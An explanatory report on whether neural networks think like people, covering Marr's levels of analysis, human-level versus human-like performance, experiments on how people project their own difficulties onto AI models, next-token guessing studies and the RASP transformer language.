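# Do Neural Networks Think Like People? Imagining Oneself in the Network's Place, and What the Evidence Shows

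## What does it mean to think like a person?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The best-known kind is the large language model, the system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often explain what a network does by imagining doing its task themselves. Someone who would solve a chess problem by picturing the board supposes that the network pictures a board too. People also tend to expect a network to struggle where they would struggle. In this report, self-projection means both of these habits. Whether it leads to true beliefs depends partly on what "thinking like a person" means, and the phrase covers several different claims. Telling them apart takes a little knowledge of what a network is.

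### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of many small units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple fixed rule. For example, if the inputs are 0.5 and 2 and their weights are 0.8 and −0.3, the total is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A common rule turns every negative total into zero, so under that rule the unit passes on 0. The other units do similarly simple calculations. They are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a large language model has billions of weights.

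Nobody sets those weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. For a language model the training material is text, which software first cuts into tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. The network takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Say the text is "The capital of Norway is" and the network gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.2. The training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. For each weight the program then works out how fast the penalty would change if the weight changed, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

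new weight = old weight − step size × (rate of change of the penalty with that weight)

After an enormous number of such steps, the predictions become good. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a program can check. No one has to specify a method for doing the tasks at either stage. As a result, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, computer scientists have created systems they do not understand, which puts them in roughly the position psychologists have always been in with people.

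A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It goes through a fixed number of layers, and the numbers that the units produce along the way are called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same once training is over. In a language model, each pass produces probabilities for the next token. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Many current models write intermediate text before their answer, called the chain of thought, which looks much like a person thinking aloud. Later passes take that text as input along with the question.

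### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether a neural network thinks like us may want to know whether it scores as well as people on some task, or whether it reaches its answers the same way. They may also be asking whether the word "think" properly applies to a network at all, or whether the network is conscious, meaning that it has any experience. People easily move from one question to the next in conversation. When a model passes a law exam, they may conclude that it reasons as lawyers do, then that it thinks, and then that perhaps it feels something, but each of these conclusions needs its own argument.

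In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed defining artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, by what it can do and not by how it does it. A system could then qualify without being conscious and without thinking or understanding in a human-like way. They agreed with the mathematician Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, which is much easier to measure. They added in a note that research into the internals of networks might one day make it possible to measure how a system does what it does.

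*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also deliberately takes no position on how a system produces its results. It lists ten cognitive faculties, including reasoning, memory, attention and metacognition (knowledge of one's own cognitive processes), and proposes placing a system on the range of human scores for each. The terms come from psychology, but the framework does not claim that a system with a high score for metacognition looks inward as people do.

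A network could match people's scores, process information as they do, or be said to think, and none of these would settle whether it is conscious. A score measures only answers, and systems with very different insides can give the same answers. Similar processing would be better evidence, but it would still leave the question open. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, separates behaviour and information processing from the causal structure of the physical system, the functions it has as an organism, and its coupling with an environment. If consciousness depends on any of those last three, a network could go through the same information-processing steps as a person and still lack it. If consciousness depends on information processing alone, matching steps would be strong evidence, but whether it does is disputed. The word "thinking" doesn't settle the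 question either, because people say that a chess computer is thinking about its move without meaning that it has experiences.

### Human-level and human-like

A system is called human-level on a task if it matches people's score, and human-like if it reaches the answer by a process that resembles the one people use.

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people a system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the skill in question, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it. A system that could do a little calculus might outperform most of the representative sample but hardly anyone who knows calculus.

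"Human-like" is also used more loosely, to describe behaviour. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls a system human-like if its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers are similar to those of a human population. Under the stricter definition above, these patterns are evidence about the process but don't themselves make a system human-like. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people items from nine published AI tests, 30 from each, on matters such as irony, moral permissibility and what other people believe. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The answer key for that test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants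 gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A network with a perfect score on that test would answer quite differently from the participants. The researchers chose these tests because they involve subjective judgements, so the gap is likely to be smaller in arithmetic.

A pocket calculator that multiplies in binary is a clear example of a system that is human-level without being human-like. To multiply 37 by 24, a person who learned long multiplication at school says four sevens are 28, writes 8 and carries 2, and goes on until the two rows, 148 and 740, add up to 888. The calculator converts 37 to 100101 and 24 to 11000. The two 1s in 11000 stand for sixteen and eight, so it shifts 100101 four places to the left (giving 592 in ordinary notation) and three places to the left (giving 296), adds the results and converts the total back to 888. It uses no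 times table, so it can't make the mistakes a person makes by misremembering one.

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block describes two devices that take in and put out decimal numbers. One converts to binary in between, and the other works in decimal throughout. They always give the same answers, but Block holds that they are "not computationally equivalent". In the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms, they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

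### What is computed, by what procedure, in what material

The usual framework for describing where two systems are alike comes from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, David Marr (1982) argued that a full understanding of any information-processing device requires explanations at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

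Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions are enough to define addition, but they don't determine whether the register uses Arabic or binary numerals, or whether it is made of cogs or transistors. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the register in a different material. Marr also cited a computer built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

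The multipliers sort out as follows.

| | What is computed | By what procedure | In what material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a pencil | The product of two numbers | Decimal digits, times table, carrying | Brain, hand and paper |
| Calculator working in decimal | The same product | Decimal digits, carrying | Transistors |
| Calculator working in binary | The same product | Binary digits, shifting and adding | Transistors |

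Marr remarked that pocket calculators generally work directly in decimal to avoid converting back and forth, so the binary calculator is a convenient but atypical example. Although the two calculators are made of the same material, the decimal one's procedure is closer to a person's than to the binary one's.

This is why a flat yes or no to "does it do it the way we do?" is usually a mistake. Ying and colleagues point out that an AI could be human-like at one of Marr's levels and not at the others. The levels also help with objections, such as the complaint that a computer can't work like a brain because the brain does many things at once and the computer does them one at a time. Marr replied that this difference belongs to the level of procedure, and that any parallel program can be rewritten as a serial one, so the difference gives no reason to think a computer couldn't do the same tasks.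 It could still be a reason to doubt that the computer does them the same way.

The number of levels isn't fixed at three. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* has five, because it splits the physical level into the three matters mentioned earlier. That paper also equates Marr's top level with behaviour, the mapping from inputs to outputs, and Ying and colleagues do much the same. This simplification is convenient, but it leaves out why the system computes that mapping, which matters for language models. Ku and colleagues put the training objective, predicting the next token, at the top level, and illustrate its effects with results on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because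 "30" is more common in ordinary text. A theory of text prediction gives a reason to expect that gap, but a theory of counting does not. Later models may well count better, but the example still shows that quite different pressures can shape a person's and a network's answers to the same question.

Even within a single level, likeness comes in degrees. The binary calculator and the schoolchild both take one number a digit at a time, shift, and add up the partial results, so a coarse description fits both. A finer description distinguishes them, because the child needs a times table and the calculator doesn't. Block describes another multiplier, less like either of them, that starts at zero and adds 37 repeatedly, counting down from 24 with each addition until the count reaches zero.

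A description of how a mind works has to stop at some level of detail. Block stops at what he calls primitive processors, parts so simple that electronics or physiology, rather than the science of the mind, explains how they work. One example is a gate that outputs a 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The computation is the same whether four volts or seven represent the 1. Block grants that the boundary is fuzzy.

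People aren't a fixed standard either. Plenty of them would work out 37 × 24 by taking 37 × 25, which is 925, and subtracting 37, while others would use a different method. Since there is no single human method for a network to match, a fairer test is whether its method falls within the range that people use, at a stated level of detail.

Finding out which method a system uses is harder than defining the levels, because right answers look the same whichever method produced them. Wrong answers are more useful because, as Marr observed, different procedures tend to fail in radically different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given too little information. Marr had relied on this himself. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised a procedure for recovering depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception did most to convince them that the brain did not use this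 procedure, and that a second one they had devised for the same task came closer.

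## Why do people imagine themselves doing a network's task, and how far does it mislead them?

Few people who use a chat assistant have studied its errors or seen its activations, but they still need some idea of what it will get right. The easiest way to form one is to think about how they would do the task themselves. This works well enough for predicting what other people will get right that most of us do it without noticing.

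### Using one's own mind as the model

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Simulating Minds* (2006), defended simulation theory, the view that people predict others largely by running their own minds on the other person's situation. Suppose Anna wants to know how Ben will react when he finds that he has missed his train by two minutes. On this view, she pretends to want what Ben wants and believe what he believes, lets her own mind respond, and attributes the response to Ben. She needs no theory of annoyance, because she can feel annoyed herself. Supporters of the main rival view think she does use a theory, consisting of everyday generalisations about what people want and do.

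Anna's method can fail if her own wishes affect the pretence, for instance if she likes stations and forgets that Ben doesn't. It also assumes that Ben's mind turns the same inputs into roughly the same outputs as hers. That is usually true of another person, but nothing guarantees it for a neural network. Anna may know exactly what text the network receives, but she still uses a human mind to process it.

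Thomas Nagel described a similar limit in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, but he argued that this told him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel was writing about experience, and someone can ask whether a network can solve an equation without deciding whether it has experiences. Still, a person who imagines solving the equation learns only how a person would solve it. Someone who tries to guess the next token instead, as the network does, is still using a human mind. But anyone can check a guess about what a network will do, unlike a guess about a bat's experience.

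The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a more general explanation in *On seeing human* (2007). They argued that people start from what they know best, which is other people and especially themselves, and then correct for the differences they know about. The correction takes knowledge and effort, so it is often too small. People anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they lack human company. At least the first two conditions apply to chat assistants, which write fluent sentences and whose users need to know when to trust them.

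Knowing that the assistant is a computer program may not stop people from imagining themselves in its place. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA, whose users credited it with understanding because of quite superficial cues.

### Expecting a network to struggle where people struggle

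If people start from themselves and correct too little, they should expect a network to fail the same questions that people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with school mathematics. They assumed that an observer judges any solver, human or machine, by a single ability. In this model, more able solvers do better on every question, and everyone does worse on harder ones. Success on a hard question is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one of low ability. Test designers use models of this kind to grade students.

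To apply the model to an AI, the observer also needs to know which questions the AI finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people mix the two kinds of difficulty:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0 for someone who doesn't project at all to 1 for someone who assumes tasks are exactly as hard for the AI as for people. They derived the formula by modeling an observer who starts with how hard a task is for people and corrects that using unreliable information about the AI. The less reliable the information, the larger λ should be. On this account, a small correction isn't necessarily careless, because the person may have little reliable information about the AI.

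The following invented numbers show how the inference goes wrong. Suppose there are only two kinds of solver, with these chances of getting a question right:

| | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| Question that people find easy | 98% | 80% |
| Question that people find hard | 60% | 20% |

If strong solvers get 60% of hard questions right and weak solvers get 20%, an observer who thinks an unknown solver is equally likely to be either kind gives it a 40% chance on a hard question. The solver then fails an easy question, which strong solvers do 2% of the time and weak solvers 20%. The probability that it is strong drops from 50% to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%, and its chance on the next hard question drops to 0.09 × 60% + 0.91 × 20%, or about 24%. If it had failed a hard question instead, its chance on the next one would have been 33%.

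This reasoning is sensible when the solver is human. But suppose the solver gets about 80% of questions right whether people find them easy or hard. Its chance on the next hard question is still about 80%. The observer who says 24% did the arithmetic correctly but is badly wrong, because the table they used describes people.

ChatGPT was close to being such a solver in August 2023, when Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school test to the version based on GPT-3.5. They measured how hard each question was for people by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly and the adults 67%, and human difficulty accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's success.

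In December 2023 they paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on these questions and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. Predictions for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, so people overrated it on the easy ones and underrated it on the hard ones. Predictions for a person fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%. Participants also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people, and strong solvers have less trouble with hard questions, so the smaller drop for ChatGPT may not mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto it. The most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person's success expected difficulty to matter about as much as the ChatGPT group did.

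Participants also drew the faulty inference from single results. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one, and raised them more when it got a hard question right than when it got an easy one right. The effect was weaker for failures. In the worked example, the two kinds of failure lead to predictions 9 points apart, while the researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 5 points for the questions they used.

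Practice could in principle correct this. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 questions one at a time to a person or an AI, and showed them after each question whether their choice had succeeded. People did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions. Someone who projects fully would never settle on that policy, because the single-ability model implies that an AI that beats people at hard questions must also beat them at easy ones. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. Presenting it as a "black box" instead lowered that share to 15% and raised the share who found the best policy from 55% to 73%. These groups had fewer than 60 people each, and in an earlier, larger sample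 the black box reduced overuse of the AI without making the best policy more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think the earlier participants had misjudged which set was harder for people.

### Odd mistakes from a parenting chatbot

People also judge mistakes by how human they look. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to a stock of answers that staff have checked, so its mistakes are good answers to the wrong question. Asked which car seat brand to buy, it might explain where to install the seat, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

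Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges in which users had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. In each pair, one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. In mid-2024 they showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two bad ones. Half saw the understandable mistakes and half saw the odd ones. The odd mistakes reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the odd mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group had used it, compared with 3.3% of the second, but those are only about 6 and 15 people.

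Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their average estimates can't both have been right, but the experiment doesn't establish which was closer. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the odd mistakes misled people, since parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful, and Dewey's measure of similarity between texts differs from a person's. But they decline to call projection a bias. A user who knows almost nothing about a system may do better to start from how people perform than to learn about each task separately, which could take a very long time. How well this works depends on how closely the system's successes follow how hard the tasks are for people, and results from one version of ChatGPT on one school test can't settle that for networks in general.

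### When a better model is worse to rely on

People also have to judge whether a model's success in one subject carries over to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgements. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, covering subjects from law to keeping track of football players who swap positions.

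For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their expectations. When they did, the revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to learn to predict them fairly well. BERT predicted a revision more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Participants who saw Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic sum, which it then got wrong. Others saw it track the football players correctly, but it then failed on an almost identical problem.

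Vafa and colleagues give a simple example of how this can make a stronger model worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model does at least as well on every question. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

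To see whether real models behave like this, they scored eight of them on how well people's confidence matched whether the models' answers were right. If *b* is a person's confidence in an answer, a right answer adds *b* to the score and a wrong one adds α × (1 − *b*), so a larger α gives more weight to doubting wrong answers. The researchers then rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, which suits someone who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who demands 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best, at 0.392.

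That reversal is weak evidence. The gap is 0.013, the published scores have no margins of error, and the confidence figures are BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. Nobody in the study chose where to use GPT-4. The scores do suggest that seeing one answer did little to help people tell where any of the models would fail. At α = 99, almost the whole score comes from questions that a model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that estimated confidence on those questions still averaged a little over 60%, both for GPT-4 and for the much weaker models.

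### Predicting what an AI would choose

Many decisions that people might hand to an AI have no right answer and depend on taste, such as how much risk to take or how much to give away. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine such decisions with small sums of money at stake. The participants then predicted what an AI would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for getting within 10% of the average choice of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

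In one task, participants could share 100 tokens with a stranger. On average they gave 27 and predicted that the AI would give 32, while GPT-4o gave 49. The researchers turned such results into an index:

index = 1 − (distance from prediction to AI's choice) ÷ (distance from prediction to AI's choice + distance from prediction to people's choice)

An index of 1 means that people predicted the AI's choice exactly, and 0 means that they predicted what people choose. Here the prediction is about 17.3 from the AI's choice and 4.4 from people's, which gives 0.20. This is the highest value in the nine tasks, and the lowest is 0.08. Even these figures can overstate the participants' accuracy, because the index ignores direction. In one gamble people staked 32 tokens on average and expected the AI to stake 36, but GPT-4o staked only 12. The index is 0.15, although the participants had adjusted their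 prediction in the wrong direction.

Predictions also varied with participants' own generosity. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. Participants' generosity also predicted what they expected in a sharing task they hadn't done themselves, so they weren't just repeating answers they remembered. Their appetite for gambling predicted those expectations much less well.

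Projecting one's own choices onto an AI may be partly reasonable. A person's own choice is some evidence about what people in general would choose, and a model trained on human writing might choose similarly. In September 2025, He and colleagues had 300 new participants predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. Experience with AI did not seem to help, since people who used it at least two days a week projected about as much as the rest and their predictions were no better.

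None of these experiments tested a model from 2025 or later, so they are better evidence about people than about current networks. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to a replication, with a different team, type of task and more recent model. It also found that people's predictions leaned towards human answers. He and colleagues expect that newer models may come closer to what people predict on average, but that the link between a person's own choices and their predictions will last longer, since people who would choose differently themselves will presumably still make different predictions about the same model.

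### The same habit among researchers

Computer scientists have warned one another about this for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope a piece of code does. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may be the first person misled by the name. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood. In 1985 Edsger Dijkstra complained that anthropomorphism was so widespread in computing that many of his colleagues didn't notice the harm it did.

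The habit seems to have grown since. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, searched the abstracts of computer science papers for wording that treats a system like a person. They hid the word for the system in each sentence and used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" fit the gap better than "it". In papers on language technology, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. They report a further rise across computer science in 2023 and 2024, and higher levels in papers on large language models. The figures for those years are hard to rely on, because the text gives a share of 48% for language-model papers by the end of 2024, but the scale of the accompanying chart stops at 30%.

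Wording is only indirect evidence of how researchers think, since they may write that a model "knows" a fact only as shorthand. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with five assumptions they believe researchers have carried over from people to models.

| Area of research | Assumption | What it has helped to produce | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | What works for people works best for models | Step-by-step reasoning in words | Reasoning in the network's activations, without words |
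| Making models safe and helpful | Models should reason about human values | Training on people's preferences | Adjusting activations directly |
| Testing | Tests for models should resemble tests for people | Exam-style benchmarks | Tests built around problems specific to models |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour comes with human-like intentions | Research on "hallucination" and "deception" | Descriptions that assume no intention |
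| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces | Structured forms of input |

They concede that these assumptions have often been productive, as the third column shows, and they want researchers to pursue the alternatives alongside human-inspired methods. One of their weaker examples is tokens, which they count as a human-derived idea because splitting text into pieces of words feels natural to people. They point to promising work on models that read raw bytes instead. But common methods choose tokens by how often sequences of characters occur together, which has little to do with how people read.

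Step-by-step reasoning is a better example. People often solve hard problems by writing out the steps, and researchers found that language models did better on such problems when prompted to do the same. Ibrahim and Cheng attribute this to the training data, which contain many worked solutions, so a prompt asking for steps steers the model towards similar text. If they are right, a researcher who imagined doing the task would have come up with a method that worked but been wrong about why.

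## What is the task like under the network's own conditions?

A language model answers questions under different conditions from a person. People who imagine themselves in a chatbot's place usually picture reading the question, thinking for as long as they need, perhaps rereading a sentence, and then replying. If they leave out the model's conditions, they will be wrong about where it has trouble. They can account for some of those conditions either by trying the network's actual task or by planning a solution using only the steps the network can take.

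### Tokens, layers and written notes

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text, and each layer updates these lists in two steps. The first step, called attention, adds information from other tokens' lists to each token's list, giving some tokens more weight than others. The second step passes each list separately through a small network.

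The network's input differs from what a person sees. A person counting the r's in "strawberry" can look at the letters, but a language model receives the word as one or a few tokens, each identified by a number that doesn't show how it is spelled. The model can answer reliably only if it learned the spelling from its training text.

The number of layers is also the same for every input, whereas a person spends longer on 37 × 24 than on 3 × 2. Suppose the task is to tell whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s (the parity problem). A person can go along the row, switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. With 200 digits, that takes up to 200 steps, each depending on the one before. A network with 50 layers can't perform that many steps in sequence in a single forward pass, so it needs a different method.

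A transformer can work on all positions in a text at once. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) explain in *Thinking Like Transformers* that its steps run through the layers, not along the text. A single attention step can compare a word with every earlier word in a long document, a task that would take a person all afternoon. But in a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so if a passage comes before the question about it, the network processes the passage without any influence from the question. When it reaches the question, it can use only what it has already computed from the passage, whereas a person could reread the passage with the question in mind.

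People can also keep a running total in their heads, but a standard transformer can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing out a token and reading it on the next pass. This is one reason writing out the steps helps. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out that doing so can turn a problem that needs many steps in a row into many predictions that need one step each.

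Finally, a language model can be trained on far more text than a person could read. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 80,000 years to read that much without a break. A model may therefore recall an answer that a person would have to work out.

### Guessing the next token

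In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people try the task that language models train on. Each player saw a random piece of web text, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed the token after it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. On the same text, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, got 56% right. GPT-Neo-125M, which has fewer than a thousandth as many weights, scored higher than every player.

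Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues that found a similar result with a podcast transcript. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, against 36% for the 2019 model GPT-2.

Naming the likeliest token isn't quite what a model trains to do, though. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next, and perplexity measures how well it does that:

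perplexity = 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂(probability given to the correct token)

Suppose a predictor gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The base-2 logarithms give penalties of 1 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 4, the same as for someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a single overconfident miss can raise it sharply. A predictor that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 nine times and one in a million the tenth time has a perplexity of about 7.4, compared with 2 if it had given 1/2 all ten times.

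Nobody can state probabilities for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 participants the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2. Participants chose one of 11 percentages, from 1% to 99%, to express how likely one candidate was compared with the other. Someone who chose 80% considered that candidate four times as likely. The researchers could calculate the probability of the correct token from enough of these ratios. For instance, if a person considers all the other tokens together three times as likely as the correct one, the correct token's probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or a quarter. The researchers estimated the combined likelihood of the other tokens from a sample of them and assumed that all participants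 had the same expectations.

By this measure too, people did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. This result is less reliable than the one about guesses, because some participants found the scoring system hard to understand and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. Poor calibration makes perplexity much worse, so a person could have good expectations about the text and still score badly.

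The guessing game has its own problem, because the players didn't know how the software cuts text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether tokenisation explained the change or whether the filter had removed things models are good at, such as rare names.

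Critics of the comparison also object that a Go program is usually called superhuman because it beats the best players from a large population, who have trained for years, while nobody has trained for years to guess tokens. This is a fair objection to calling the models superhuman, and five hours of practice is too little to meet it. It matters less for self-projection, since the person imagining the network's task hasn't trained for years either.

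Shlegeris and colleagues argue that writing and predicting are different tasks, in reply to the objection that people must in some sense be better at language than GPT-2 because they write much better. After "She put the kettle on and", a writer needs one good continuation, while a predictor has to divide its probability among "made", "waited", "sat" and everything else that might follow, including other people's clumsy wording and typos. A person who imagines continuing the text is usually imagining the writer's task.

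Models trained only to predict text have become much better at it since these experiments, so their lead over untrained people has presumably grown. Chat assistants are a less direct comparison, because developers train them further to give good answers, which can make them worse at predicting ordinary web text.

### Doing a vision network's job

Andrej Karpathy tried something similar in 2014 with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers used to compare vision networks. A network had five guesses at the category of each photograph. Karpathy practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500 more. He got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the winning network that year. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. Karpathy had trouble telling apart the many breeds of dog, and sometimes didn't realise the right category existed. GoogLeNet had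 more trouble with small or thin objects and with colour-filtered photographs. In early 2015, Microsoft researchers reported a network with an error of 4.94% on the full test set. People often cite 5.1% as human performance, although it is one well-practised person's score.

In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to guess how a vision network had labelled images that look like abstract patterns or television static, but that the network confidently labels as familiar objects. Participants saw each image with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from the other images, and tried to pick the network's. In the first experiment they succeeded 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests people can sometimes take a network's point of view when they try. But choosing between two labels is much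 easier than coming up with one, and a single stripe may be enough to rule out the wrong answer. In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020), Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images and the design of the test.

### A language containing only the network's steps

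In all these experiments, people did the network's task but could still think as humans do. Weiss and colleagues also restricted how the task could be done by designing RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes RASP as a way of putting programmers in the transformer's position.

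A RASP program starts with the tokens and their positions. It can calculate something at each position separately, as the small network in each layer does. To move information between positions, it has to use two operations that together correspond to attention. "Select" compares every pair of positions and records a yes or no for each, and "aggregate" then averages the values at the selected positions. A program can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles RASP programs into transformer weights.

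Here is a program that counts how often each letter of a word occurs, treating each letter as one token:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
counts = selector_width(same)
```

The first line compares every letter with every letter. For "hello" it produces this selection matrix:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| **e** | no | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
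| **l** | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| **l** | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| **o** | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 |

The second line counts the yeses in each row, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Attention averages values and doesn't add them, so the program has to work out the count from an average. A marker symbol stands before the word, and each letter selects the marker as well as its own copies. The program gives the marker the value 1 and every letter the value 0, and takes the average. Each l selects three positions, the marker and the two l's, so its average is 1/3. One divided by 1/3 is 3, and subtracting 1 for the marker leaves 2.

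A person would probably go through the word letter by letter and keep a tally. The RASP program makes all 25 comparisons at once and needs no extra steps for a longer word. It also lets each letter use information from later ones, which some transformers allow but a language model doesn't. With that restriction, the first l couldn't select the second, and the answer would be 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

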